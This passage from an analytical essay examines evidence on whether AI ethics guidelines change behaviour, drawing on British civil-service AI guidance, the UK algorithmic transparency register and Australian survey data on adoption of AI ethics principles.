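*Good apples in good barrels*, a later article on the same question, cautions that the finding about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. It also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, though they are presumably not the employees who most need restraining. Studies that only compare workplaces are also hard to interpret, because a company that disciplines people for breaking its code probably hires, trains and supervises them differently too, and any of these differences could explain better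 conduct.

Kish-Gephart and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. The ACM experiment measured only intentions, so it might understate how much a code influences behaviour at work. However, Kish-Gephart's finding doesn't show that codes were among these factors.

For most AI ethics guidelines, the evidence on enforcement is of limited use, because nobody enforces them.

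### Recalling the Ten Commandments

A text might work without enforcement by reminding people of values they already hold. The best-known evidence is an experiment published in 2008 by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. They gave 229 people four minutes to find numbers that added up to exactly 10 in a series of grids. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Some participants handed in their worksheets, while others kept them and could claim any score they liked.

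Before the task, the researchers asked some people to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could, and others to list ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, people who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Those who could not cheat solved about 3.1, whichever list they had written. Recalling the Commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating. The study contributed to policy recommendations for President Obama.

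Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a procedure the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories. Participants who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after listing books, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the original effect. The data were reasonably compatible with effects ranging from 0.09 fewer grids to 0.31 more (the 95% confidence interval). The original reduction of 1.45 grids is far outside that range. Laboratories with more religious participants did not get significantly different results.

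This null result is much stronger than the ACM experiment's. On the hard-drive vignette, the two groups of professionals gave nearly identical answers, but the data could not rule out that the code had shifted them by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The replication was large enough to rule out all but a very small benefit in the conditions it tested, and it measured what people did when money was at stake.

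However, there was hardly any cheating in the replication for the reminder to reduce. In the original experiment, people who had listed books claimed 1.16 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not. In the replication, the difference was 0.15, and the confidence interval included zero. The replication therefore removes the main evidence that moral reminders work, but it is weaker evidence of what a reminder would do in a workplace where cheating is common.

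### Evidence about AI developers

Writers on AI have cited the ACM experiment as evidence about ethics guidelines in general. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does so, and notes that there is still little research on putting ethical principles into practice in software development. Experiments that randomly assign a guideline to AI developers or officials and then measure their decisions still seem scarce.

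Researchers can count what developers write down more easily than they can measure whether a code changes decisions. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 files of developers' instructions to AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change software. It used a language model to classify the contents and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the 8,893 software projects. Most concerned accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability, which also appear in published guidelines.

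These figures measure how often developers express certain values. They do not establish whether any guideline led them to do so, and there is some reason to doubt that one did. Public guidelines aim mainly to protect society and a product's users, whereas the statements in the files mostly concerned developers and maintainers. An instruction to record every code change counts towards accountability, but programmers had good practical reasons to keep such records long before AI guidelines existed.

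## British guidance for civil servants: teaching values without deciding cases

Participants in the ACM experiment read a code only once. The British government's guidance for its own staff gives a project team some values to discuss, asks the team to return to the values throughout the work, and leaves most decisions to the team.

An early example is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a short web page for everyone who works on a government AI project. It starts from the view that AI developers rarely intend harm, and that most harm comes from misuse, careless design or effects that nobody thought through. The page is only a summary, and the details are in a much longer guide with the same title from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

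### Four values and four principles

The longer guide, Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), has three layers. The broadest contains four values: respect the dignity of individuals, connect with each other sincerely and openly, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protect justice and the public interest. Leslie calls them the SUM values because they are meant to "support, underwrite, and motivate" responsible work. Each comes with several instructions, such as safeguarding people's right to be heard (respect) or minimising the risk of misuse (care). A team uses the values first to judge whether a project is ethically permissible, and later to think about its effects.

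Four principles for building the system sit below the values: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, or FAST. Sustainability here means attention to a system's effects on people and society, and it includes accuracy, reliability and security. Leslie treats fairness and sustainability as qualities the system should have, and accountability and transparency as ways for other people to check that it has them. The most concrete layer is a set of procedures for applying the values and principles at each stage of a project.

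The routine is to "reflect, act, and justify" continuously, with more effort when the stakes are higher. In the government's example, a spam filter needs much less thought than a model that identifies vulnerable children. Leslie does not rank the values. When two of them conflict, team leaders should encourage discussion of "how to weigh the values against one another".

### Ranking benefit claims

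Suppose a benefits department wants a model that ranks claims by how likely they are to contain fraud or a mistake, so that staff can review the most suspicious ones. The Department for Work and Pensions has already piloted something similar, according to the Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*. A machine-learning model flagged payments as potentially fraudulent, and the department used it to stop payments before making them. The department planned to extend the system without having published an analysis of how it affected different groups.

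The imaginary team starts by using the four values to consider whether it should build the model at all. Care counts against building it, because a claimant under review may have to wait for rent money. The public interest counts in favour, because money lost to fraud can't go to anyone else. The guidance doesn't indicate how many delayed payments are worth one prevented fraud, so two careful teams could reach opposite answers.

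If the team goes ahead, it needs training data, and the obvious source is the department's past investigations. Investigators may have checked claims from one district more often than others. They would then have found more fraud there even if the true rates were equal, and a model trained on their findings would overestimate fraud in that district. Leslie warns that prejudiced past decisions can become the "ground truth" that a model learns to reproduce. The team has to start a Dataset Factsheet early in the project, recording where the data came from and what team members think of their quality. The guide therefore rules out using the old files without examining them, though it can't set a limit on how much bias is acceptable.

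The team must also look for hidden proxies, which are harmless-looking data that stand in for something like ethnicity. Postcodes are a familiar example. Household size is harder to judge because it may be relevant to how much somebody should receive but may also differ between ethnic groups. Leslie excludes features that are "unreasonable, morally objectionable, or unjustifiable", and colleagues could easily disagree about whether household size is any of these.

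The guide comes close to setting a rule on the choice of model. Some models are too complex for anyone to confirm that their conclusions about people are free of discrimination. Leslie says that teams working with social or demographic data should avoid these models and choose more transparent ones. If an opaque model would recover 10% more overpaid money than a simple one, the team should still use the simple one. The guide also requires a system to apply the same procedure to every claimant, so a manager could not have the ranking adjusted for one named person.

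The guide gives much less help with deciding whether the results are fair. Here are some invented results for two groups of claimants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims containing fraud or a mistake | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, sent for review | 60 | 120 |
| Correct claims sent for review | 90 | 80 |
| Total sent for review | 150 | 200 |

In both groups, 10% of people with correct claims are reviewed needlessly (90 out of 900 in group A, and 80 out of 800 in group B), so one official concludes that the model is fair. A colleague objects that it sends 20% of group B for review and only 15% of group A. Somebody else thinks group A has more reason to complain, because 60% of its reviews fall on people whose claims were correct, compared with 40% in group B.

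The team could equalise the review rates by sending 50 more claims from group A for review. But only 40 faulty claims remain in that group, so at least 10 of the extra reviews would fall on people whose claims were correct, and correct claims would no longer have the same chance of review in both groups. Leslie's minimum requirement is that a system should not have "discriminatory or inequitable impacts". All three officials could accept this wording and still disagree about the model.

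They may also disagree about what to tell claimants. Under the transparency principle, the team must be able to explain in everyday language why the model ranked a claim as it did. But a full explanation might also help fraudsters, which is the problem that divided the two bank managers.

### The newer guidance

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) has ten principles. It updates a January 2024 framework on generative AI and extends it to other kinds of AI. Several principles, such as knowing how to use AI securely, involving commercial colleagues early and having the necessary skills, concern competence more than ethics. The government also supplies a poster of each principle for display in offices.

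For the team ranking benefit claims, the Playbook adds some firmer requirements. Humans should validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. The team should have a documented process for review and escalation, with a board to oversee it. The team should also be open to concluding that AI is the wrong tool. If a transparency scheme covers the department, it must publish information about the model.

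Human validation solves only part of the problem. Choosing whose claim to review may not count as a high-risk decision, although stopping someone's payment surely would. A caseworker who reads each claim at the top of the list can clear people the model wrongly flagged. But the caseworker sees only the claims the model selected, and can't tell from them whether it selects too many people from one group.

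In December 2025 the UK Government replaced its general Data Ethics Framework, which dated from 2016, with the *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025). The new version has seven principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. The update drew on feedback from more than 100 users across government, according to the Government Digital Service's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). A self-assessment tool accompanies the framework.

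The new framework discusses conflicts between principles, such as when more demographic information may help a team find bias but reduce people's privacy. The claims team faces this conflict because it needs to know each claimant's group to fill in the table above. The framework recommends consulting affected communities and human rights law, considering what is necessary and proportionate, and monitoring the outcome. This is sensible advice on how to decide, but it leaves the decision to the team.

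The law settles some questions that the principles leave open. Public bodies have a duty under equality law to consider how their work affects different groups, and the framework tells teams to document this. But publishing the resulting assessment is only "good practice". A department that analysed its fraud model and kept the analysis private would fall short of the recommendation without breaking a requirement.

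The Playbook and the new framework are the current guidance for the whole of government. According to the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption*, an interactive version of the framework was due in April 2026. The 2019 page is still on GOV.UK, with no withdrawal notice. Departments also have their own guidance. The Ministry of Justice's *Principles to practice* (2025) introduces a framework with activities and questionnaires for project design, model development and deployment.

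An official who read the 2019 guide, the Playbook and the new framework would find 25 headline values and principles, many of them overlapping. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life asked the government to clarify which principles applied to AI in the public sector, according to its *AI follow up report*. Five years later, UKAuthority's *GDS to update Data Ethics Framework* (2025) reported that the government's data ethics team was still finding that users struggled with the amount of guidance and the lack of signposting. The introduction to the UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* acknowledges that guidance can be "lengthy, complex and sometimes overly abstract".

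### Why leave so much to judgement?

One reason to teach values without deciding cases is that nobody can foresee the cases. The 2019 guidance could not have listed the problems of chatbots that draft replies to the public, and the government's 2024 framework on generative AI was replaced after only 13 months. Leslie's advice to look for hidden proxies, however, applies just as well to systems built since 2019.

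Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, describe a trade-off in which detailed guidance gives better instructions for one kind of case, while more general guidance helps people decide consistently across many. This favours broad wording when projects have little in common, but less so when the same decision keeps coming up, as it did for Kaplow's dry cleaners. Many public bodies could use a model to choose which claims, tax returns or premises to inspect, so a shared rule on fair selection would probably be worth writing.

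Broad values also let people work together without agreeing on moral theory. One official may oppose using postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity because it causes misery and destroys trust, and another because everyone has a right to equal treatment, whatever the consequences. Leslie draws on both bioethics and human rights, and a team can use the resulting vocabulary without choosing between them. This works as long as the theories recommend the same action. In the case of the two groups of claimants, the first official might accept more reviews in group B if they recovered enough money for people in need, while the second might not.

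Another argument is that precise checklists encourage box-ticking. A team could complete every field of a Dataset Factsheet without asking whether the data were good enough. Blanchard and colleagues expect compliance to be superficial if an organisation measures it only with numbers.

They are just as critical of open questions. The US Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the American military adopt commercial technology, gives project teams questions such as "have you clearly defined tasks?" The researchers expect vague answers because there are no criteria for what counts as clear. They also object that such guidance leaves difficult ethical decisions to staff who may have no expertise in ethics, which they call unacceptable in a high-risk field like defence. Stopping someone's income is also serious, and a data analyst in a benefits office is unlikely to have more training in ethics than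 one in the military.

The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff makes a more ambitious case for attitudes, arguing that people who build AI need virtues such as justice, honesty, responsibility and care. These are lasting dispositions that a person takes along to the next project, including one that no guideline covers. An analyst who cares about claimants may ask what happens to people during a review even if no form contains the question. Hagendorff has also complained, in a passage that Blanchard and colleagues quote, that technical staff regard ethics as "some kind of 'add-on' to technical concerns", a view that an analyst with the right dispositions would not share.

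This convincingly describes a good official, but it is much less clear that a document can produce one. In the ACM experiment, reading a code had no detectable effect on people's answers, although months of training and discussion might achieve more than a few minutes of reading.

### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives reasons to doubt that principles can guide AI development in this way. He observes that many AI guidelines share principles much like those of medical ethics, such as respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and acting justly. Doctors have used such principles with some success, but he argues that medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

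Doctors share a common aim, the patient's health, and have fiduciary duties, meaning obligations to put the patient's interests first. Developers in companies have their main duties to shareholders, and the people their systems judge are often not their customers. Mittelstadt allows that a commitment to public service may be implicit in public institutions, so this objection is weaker for civil servants. It still has some force because the claims team serves the claimant under review, other claimants and taxpayers, whose interests conflict. If the department buys the model from a supplier, its designers will also have commercial duties.

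Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has since moved from paternalism towards respect for patients' choices. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee syphilis study led to American rules on research. Mittelstadt finds nothing comparable in AI development, where people come from many disciplines and may never see the people their work has harmed.

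Britain has at least one small counterexample, in which a public failure contributed to a specific duty. In 2020 an algorithm that estimated exam grades during the pandemic unfairly benefited pupils at private schools. The following year the government launched a transparency scheme, which created a duty to publish information but not a duty to be fair. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, presents the scheme as a response to problems of this kind.

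The other two supports are proven methods and accountability. Doctors seldom reason directly from a principle such as autonomy. They rely on hospital policies, ethics committees and precedents from similar cases. In AI, somebody has to turn "fairness" into a general norm and then into a design requirement, making a new value judgement at each step. Mittelstadt points out that agreement on the principle doesn't justify the requirements people derive from it. The three officials who disagreed about groups A and B had all accepted the same principle. Doctors are also accountable to professional bodies, which can punish serious misconduct. A British department does answer to courts, auditors and Parliament, but they are more likely to question the department than the analyst who chose the threshold.

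He concludes from these differences that shared principles can hide deep disagreement. Philosophers call fairness and dignity essentially contested concepts, meaning that people sincerely disagree about what they require. At best, this vagueness lets people adapt a principle to its context, but at worst they build something before discovering that they never agreed on what the principle required.

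Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, accepts that AI development is not much like medicine, but argues that the principles do not depend on the two being alike. The best-known defenders of the medical principles, Beauchamp and Childress, base them on "common morality", which applies to everyone's conduct. Building an AI system is human conduct, so the principles apply to it whether or not programmers have a professional body.

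On this view, a principle is something to interpret and weigh, rather than an instruction that a programmer can simply follow. Ratti sees the ethicist's task as guiding discussion so that people interpret the principles well in a particular context. He distinguishes this from work on a system's internal design, such as adding a mathematical fairness constraint, and argues that critics often judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. Dismissing "respect dignity" because it doesn't specify which line of code to change would be a mistake of that kind.

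Ratti seems right that the principles apply, since a benefits office should care about fairness even if nobody licenses its data analysts. But Ratti's reply makes Mittelstadt's point about methods more important. If a community has to turn principles into practice, somebody in it has to do that work, and others have to be able to find the result. Otherwise every team has to work out for itself what "fairness" requires. Medical principles also need what Mittelstadt calls "specification and balancing", and medicine has institutions that do it.

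The civil service is better placed than a scattered industry to build such institutions, because its staff work for connected public bodies. If the claims team wrote down which view of fairness it chose and why, a team with a similar model could start from that decision and improve on it. The transparency register is the closest thing Britain has to a collection of such records, although its purpose is to inform the public.

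### Counting transparency records

The register belongs to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, or ATRS, a government template for describing algorithmic tools. Each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The template covers tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact directly with the public, so it would probably apply to a model that ranks benefit claims. Departments must use it, as must other central government bodies that deal with the public. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector.

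Unlike attitudes, records are easy to count:

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| After the 2022 pilots | 6 |
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| July 2025 | "over 70" |
| November 2025 | "over 36" |
| April 2026 | 125 |

The first six records came from trials in government bodies, police forces and regulators, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory. Publication then almost stopped. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, surveyed public bodies about AI, and only eight of 32 said they were "always or usually compliant" with the ATRS, Computer Weekly reports. The register held seven records when the auditors published this in March 2024, so at least one of the eight had probably published nothing. It may have had no tool that required a record, but some organisations also seem to have judged themselves generously.

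A year later the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, cited the 33 records available in January. It asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to report within six months on whether departments were complying. The department agreed that there should be more records and expected publication to speed up.

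Publication did speed up, although ministers' answers to Parliament make this hard to follow. In *Public Sector*, Clark (2025) gave over 70 records in July, while Murray (2025) gave "over 36" in November. The second figure was strictly true but presumably out of date. By April 2026 there were 125 records. *Designing transparency for government AI* also reports that the government had met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool it had identified in departments by March of that year.

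That target left out the public bodies attached to departments, tools that arrived after March 2025, and any unidentified tools. Meeting it shows that departments worked through a list, but without a reliable count of the tools in use, nobody can tell from 125 records how much of the government's use of algorithms the list covered.

The register's growth probably shows that pressure works. It gained seven records in its first 28 months and 118 in the next 25. During this time the government made publication compulsory (in February 2024 according to Murray, or in 2025 according to the OECD article), MPs asked critical questions, and ministers set a deadline. Departments probably also had more AI tools to report, so the requirement may not explain all of the increase. But the values in the 2019 guidance had been available throughout the slow period without leading many departments to publish.

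The number of published records is very weak evidence of whether officials have absorbed those values. A team that argued for weeks about the fairness of its model and a team that never discussed it can each publish one record. An expert might be able to tell the two teams apart from the detailed part of each record, but not from the total. A department may also have many records simply because it uses many algorithms. And if a team applies the four values, decides that ranking claims would do more harm than good and abandons the project, it will have no record to publish, even though the guidance led it to stop.

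The UK Government's *Data Ethics Framework* (2020) included a scale for teams to score their own projects and find the parts that needed more work. It may have been useful for that, but it would be a poor measure of attitudes, because a team that had learned to notice more problems might give itself a lower score than one that had noticed none.

A better measure would test whether the guidance changes what officials notice, which is its purpose. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of civil servants to work through the guidance with their teams. Some months later, they would give everyone the file of an unfamiliar project with a hidden fault, such as training data from investigators who had concentrated on one district, and ask what they would want to know before approving it. If 30% of those without the training spotted the fault, the study would need about 90 people in each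 group to detect a rise to 50% reliably. The project should be of a kind the training never mentioned, since the main argument for teaching attitudes is that they carry over to new situations.

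## Australia's AI Ethics Principles: what organisations say and what they do

Asking organisations whether they follow a guideline is much quicker than testing what officials notice in an unfamiliar project, which would take months. The Australian government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019, and the research company Fifth Quadrant has surveyed executives about responsible AI since 2021. In its 2024 survey, on average, 78% of executives agreed with statements based on the principles, but only 29% had adopted the practice that Fifth Quadrant chose as an example of each principle.

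The survey suggests that it is very easy for an executive to agree with a principle, but it can't establish that about half of these organisations were breaking principles they claimed to follow.

### Eight principles and a pilot

*Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability and accountability. Contestability, the least familiar term, means that when an AI system "significantly impacts" someone, there should be "a timely process to allow people to challenge the use or ...".

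The department adds that the threshold for a significant impact depends on the context. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a mortgage, the impact is surely significant, but two managers could disagree about whether a slightly higher interest rate counts. They could also disagree about whether "timely" means three days or three months.

CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial* reported that several large companies, including Telstra, Microsoft and two of Australia's biggest banks, had agreed to try out the principles. According to InnovationAus, Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, called the launch a PR exercise that wouldn't change what companies did.

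CommBank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021), an article by one of the pilot's participants, reports that businesses found fairness harder to judge and measure than some other principles. Businesses that bought AI systems accepted that they were still accountable for them, but relied on the sellers to explain how the systems made decisions and what data had gone into them. Developers, meanwhile, lost control of a system once they had sold it.

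*AI Principles to Practice* (2022), a report by the Australian think tank CEDA, describes much the same difficulties after workshops with CEDA's members. Of the workshop participants, 88% said that trust and consumer confidence in AI would be a high or very high priority in future, while 12% said it was a priority now.

### Eight statements and eight practices

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) surveyed 413 executives responsible for AI development in their organisations. They said whether they agreed with a statement about each principle, and which of 38 practices their organisation had adopted. Fifth Quadrant then paired each statement with one of the practices:

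| Principle | Agreed with the statement | Example practice | Had adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 82% | Assessing the system's impact on people, society and the environment | 26% |
| Human-centred values | 77% | Assessing risks and opportunities for human rights | 22% |
| Fairness | 69% | Choosing fairness metrics that suit the system's purpose | 35% |
| Privacy and security | 84% | Reporting security vulnerabilities | 31% |
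| Reliability and safety | 82% | Carrying out safety risk assessments | 37% |
| Transparency | 76% | Publicly reporting what the system can and can't do | 29% |
| Contestability | 73% | Setting up recourse for members of the public whom the system harms | 30% |
| Accountability | 79% | Giving named roles responsibility for AI | 27% |

Fifth Quadrant owns the index jointly with Catriona Wallace, who came up with the idea. The department that published the principles sponsors the index through the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption, so the department might prefer good results. Fifth Quadrant also advertises help for organisations that want to improve, so it has some interest in finding that they need it. These interests don't show that the figures are wrong, but nobody independent of Fifth Quadrant and the department has checked the answers against what the organisations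 did.

### How much the contestability gap can prove

For contestability, 73% of executives agreed that their organisation had a timely process for challenging its AI systems, and 30% had set up recourse for members of the public. The summary gives only these totals, so the share that agreed but had no recourse mechanism could be anywhere from 43% to 70%, or about 178 to 289 of the 413 organisations. It would be 43% if every organisation with a mechanism also agreed, and 70% if every organisation without one agreed.

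According to a later edition of the index, 79 of the 413 organisations were still introducing AI, so they may have had no AI decisions for anyone to challenge. Even if all 79 were in the group with a process but no mechanism, that group would still include about 100 organisations that were already using AI.

But the statement and the practice are about different things. A process for challenging a decision need not include recourse, which means putting the harm right. A manufacturer that uses AI only to plan its employees' shifts might also have a good appeals process for employees and none for the public. It would truthfully agree with the statement and report that it had not adopted the practice.

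The following year's survey can be used to estimate how much this mismatch matters. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) also covered a practice much closer to the principle, a formal process for individuals or businesses to challenge AI-driven decisions. Only 36% of organisations had one, compared with 30% for recourse. Agreement with the contestability statement had risen to 80%, so using the better-matched practice narrows the 2025 gap from 50 percentage points to 44, which is still large.

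Fifth Quadrant put 70 organisations in its lowest group, "Emerging". Of these, 69% agreed that they had a timely process for challenges, but no more than 19% had adopted any single one of the 45 practices in the survey. At least half of the group must therefore have claimed a process without reporting a formal one. Perhaps they counted an email address for complaints, or a promise that a manager would look into any problem. The principle doesn't rule out either, because it doesn't define a process.

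### Weaker pairs and unchecked answers

The statement and the practice match less well for some other principles than for contestability. The privacy statement was that the organisation's AI systems comply with the relevant regulations, and the example practice was reporting security vulnerabilities. A company could obey every privacy law and have no vulnerability to report, so readers can learn almost nothing from the 53-point gap about how many companies fell short of the privacy principle.

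An example practice can also make an organisation look better than it is. The Gradient Institute's *Three habits to cultivate when converting ethical AI principles* warns that different ways of implementing the same principle can have very different effects. The institute has seen organisations focus too much on balancing fairness against accuracy inside the algorithm. A lender that carefully chose a fairness metric would count as having adopted the practice, even if correcting its data would have helped applicants more.

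Both sets of answers are also self-reported. In 2025 the executives had about 15 minutes to complete the whole online survey, including questions on 45 practices. Some probably exaggerated. Others may not have known what colleagues in another department were doing, which would make adoption look too low. The published reports describe no test of whether two executives from the same company would give the same answers. Such a test would be cheap and would show how reliable the survey is.

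Researchers can check practices more thoroughly than a survey allows, but this takes much longer and needs the company's cooperation. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) assessed AI systems at a multinational company with more than 50 business units. They collected written answers, interviewed staff, and compared the practices people reported with internal documents. Researchers without access to a company's internal records can score it from public documents, as some have done with American companies' voluntary pledges.

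Even a perfect record of practices would not show how many times the contestability principle was breached. A breach happens when an AI system significantly affects somebody who then has no timely way to challenge it. To count breaches, a researcher would have to find the people affected and decide which effects were significant, and the principle does not define "significant".

The survey also doesn't show whether the principles had an effect. In 2024, 67% of executives knew about them, from 45% in the lowest group to 94% in the highest. Fifth Quadrant takes the high awareness as a sign that the government's promotion of the principles was having a significant impact. But organisations in the highest group tend to be larger and to have used AI for longer, so they may employ more people whose job is to read government guidance and set up procedures.

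### Half marks for plans

In 2025 Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 decision-makers, recruited through an online panel, at organisations with at least 20 employees. The average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than the year before. An organisation gets two points for each recommended practice it has implemented, one for each it plans to implement, and none otherwise. Because plans earn points, the score overstates the share of practices that organisations have adopted. Fifth Quadrant also weights the practices so that five broad areas count equally.

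A company that planned all 45 practices but had implemented none would score 50. That score is above the national average and would put the company in the second-highest group, "Implementing".

The average practice was in place at 32% of organisations, so implemented practices contributed roughly 32 of the 43 points and plans the other 11. Plans may indicate where companies are heading, but they don't help a customer who wants to challenge a decision today.

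In the best-known result of the 2025 edition, Fifth Quadrant (2025) announced that 58% of organisations claimed confidence in their human oversight but only 23% had "fully implemented" it. The 58% rated themselves at least 8 out of 10 for having effective ways for people to control a system or step in. The 23% had specific oversight measures for the self-learning or autonomous nature of their systems, which is a narrower requirement and may not suit a simple system.

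The size of the gap depends heavily on which practice Fifth Quadrant compares with which claim. A better match for the confidence question is whether respondents had mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions. 37% did, which reduces the gap from 35 points to 21. For record-keeping the gap is only three points, as 52% were highly confident in their records and 49% kept comprehensive documentation of how they developed their AI.

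The low rate of checking suppliers' claims is harder to explain away. About two thirds of organisations used AI systems from outside suppliers, but only 21% had assessed a supplier's claims about performance. Even if all of that 21% were buyers, fewer than a third of buyers had checked such claims. The companies in the pilot had recognised years earlier that they depended on information from suppliers.

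### From eight principles to ten guardrails

The government began adding detail in September 2024 with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). Despite its name, this was a guideline, not a technical standard. It contained ten "guardrails" on subjects such as risk management, testing and data protection. The seventh was that organisations should set up processes for "people impacted by AI systems" to challenge those systems. The impact no longer had to be significant, which removed one source of disagreement and greatly increased the number of people who could complain.

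The ninth guardrail was the most useful for checking compliance, because it called for organisations to keep records that third parties could use to assess whether they were following the guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* says that organisations "must" maintain these records, including an inventory of AI systems, but this created no legal duty because the whole document was voluntary.

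The government was also proposing mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which the first nine voluntary guardrails closely matched. TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* describes a version that would require companies to give authorities their records on request and undergo formal assessments. A company that expected this to become law had good reason to start keeping records early.

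In Fifth Quadrant's next survey, in April and May 2025, 33% of organisations said they had the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in place, but the average index score fell from 44 to 43. This is only weak evidence that the guardrails had little effect, because Fifth Quadrant had expanded its list of practices from 38 to 45 to match them, and more of the organisations using AI were newcomers. A survey after seven months might also be too early to find much change.

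### From ten guardrails to six practices

Companies had asked for something simpler and easier to act on. In October 2025 the government replaced the guardrails with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance has a short version for organisations new to AI and a much longer one for specialists. In *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), the law firm Allens welcomed the guidance's "detailed, actionable implementation steps".

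An inspector visiting the bank would have much more to check under the longer version. The bank should name an accountable person for each AI system and get that person's documented approval before using it. It should keep a register with 11 kinds of information about each system, including its purpose, training data, test results and known risks. It should write down and publicise a process for handling challenges, then review the challenges for signs of wider problems. Two inspectors would probably agree on whether the bank had done each of these things.

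They might still disagree about whether a rejected mortgage applicant had a fair chance to challenge the decision. In the short version, the strength of the channel "should match how serious the impact is", which again leaves the bank to decide what is serious. Neither version gives a deadline for a reply, and the bank could reject every challenge even if it published its process and recorded each one.

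Much of the added detail concerns procedure, and the organisation often sets the criteria. Under the longer version, it chooses which stakeholders' needs its policies will address and defines which risks are acceptable. A bank could decide to tolerate a high rate of wrongful refusals, document that choice and stay within its own limit. The 2019 fairness principle was vague, but it stated that AI systems should not result in unfair discrimination, regardless of how much risk a company was willing to accept.

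Some content also became less prominent. The guardrail about letting third parties assess compliance is no longer a headline practice. The short version recommends documentation mainly so that an organisation can audit and review its own governance. The longer version still mentions external audits, and its register is meant to support "future conformance assessments", but a small business that reads only the short version would not learn this. The first of the 2019 principles was that AI should benefit individuals, society and the environment, but the detailed steps mention the environment only as part of a company's existing commitments on environmental, social and governance issues.

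The National AI Centre says it has kept all the earlier practices, and provides a table showing where each one went. The table contains errors. For example, it lists one step from the old contestability guardrail under item 2.4.2, but the second practice ends at 2.3.2. Most likely, someone renumbered the items without updating the table, so the step may well still exist elsewhere. But a company that had organised its records around the guardrails would have to find it on its own.

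The same document presents the averages of 78% for agreement and 29% for adoption as findings of the 2025 index, but they come from the 2024 edition. Repeating the calculation with the 2025 figures gives 80% for agreement, a slight rise, and 29% for adoption of the eight example practices, almost unchanged.

The 2019 principles are still online, but since December 2025 the department has described them in the past tense, saying they "guided" businesses and governments.

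### Organisations that tested themselves

Fifth Quadrant also turned its index into an online self-assessment. In 2026 it published results from nearly 250 organisations in *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Only 17% had oversight measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems, and 21% offered recourse to members of the public harmed by AI. The most common practice, at 53%, was engaging business leaders on responsible AI, which organisations seem to find easier than setting up ways to correct AI's mistakes.

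The average score was 44, and Fifth Quadrant argues that its closeness to the previous 43 suggests a fair picture of the country. The similarity is less reassuring than it looks, because the two groups of organisations were quite different:

| | 2025 survey | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 43 | 44 |
| In the lowest group | 17% | 31% |
| In the highest group | 12% | 21% |
| Had engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
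| Had recourse for the public | 30% | 21% |

The self-assessment attracted more organisations at both extremes, and their scores happened to average out to nearly the same figure. Because organisations chose whether to take part, the fall in recourse from 30% to 21% doesn't show that any of them removed a mechanism. Without a comparison group, the results also can't show whether the new guidance was working.

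The organisations that assessed themselves, however, rated their ability to use AI responsibly at only 5.9 out of 10 on average, whereas the executives in the 2025 survey had given their organisations 7.4 for the ability to design and build a responsible AI system. The questions and samples differed, but people may also be franker when they are trying to find out what their organisation needs to fix.

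## The EU guidelines for trustworthy AI: from principles to checklist to law

Australia has rewritten its AI guidance twice since 2019, and it is still voluntary. The European Union also began with a voluntary text in 2019, but later made much of its content law. One requirement, technical robustness, appears in four EU texts: ethics guidelines, a self-assessment checklist, the AI Act, and an unfinished technical standard. Technical robustness includes accuracy, which is roughly how often a system gets the right answer, and the ability to keep working when conditions change.

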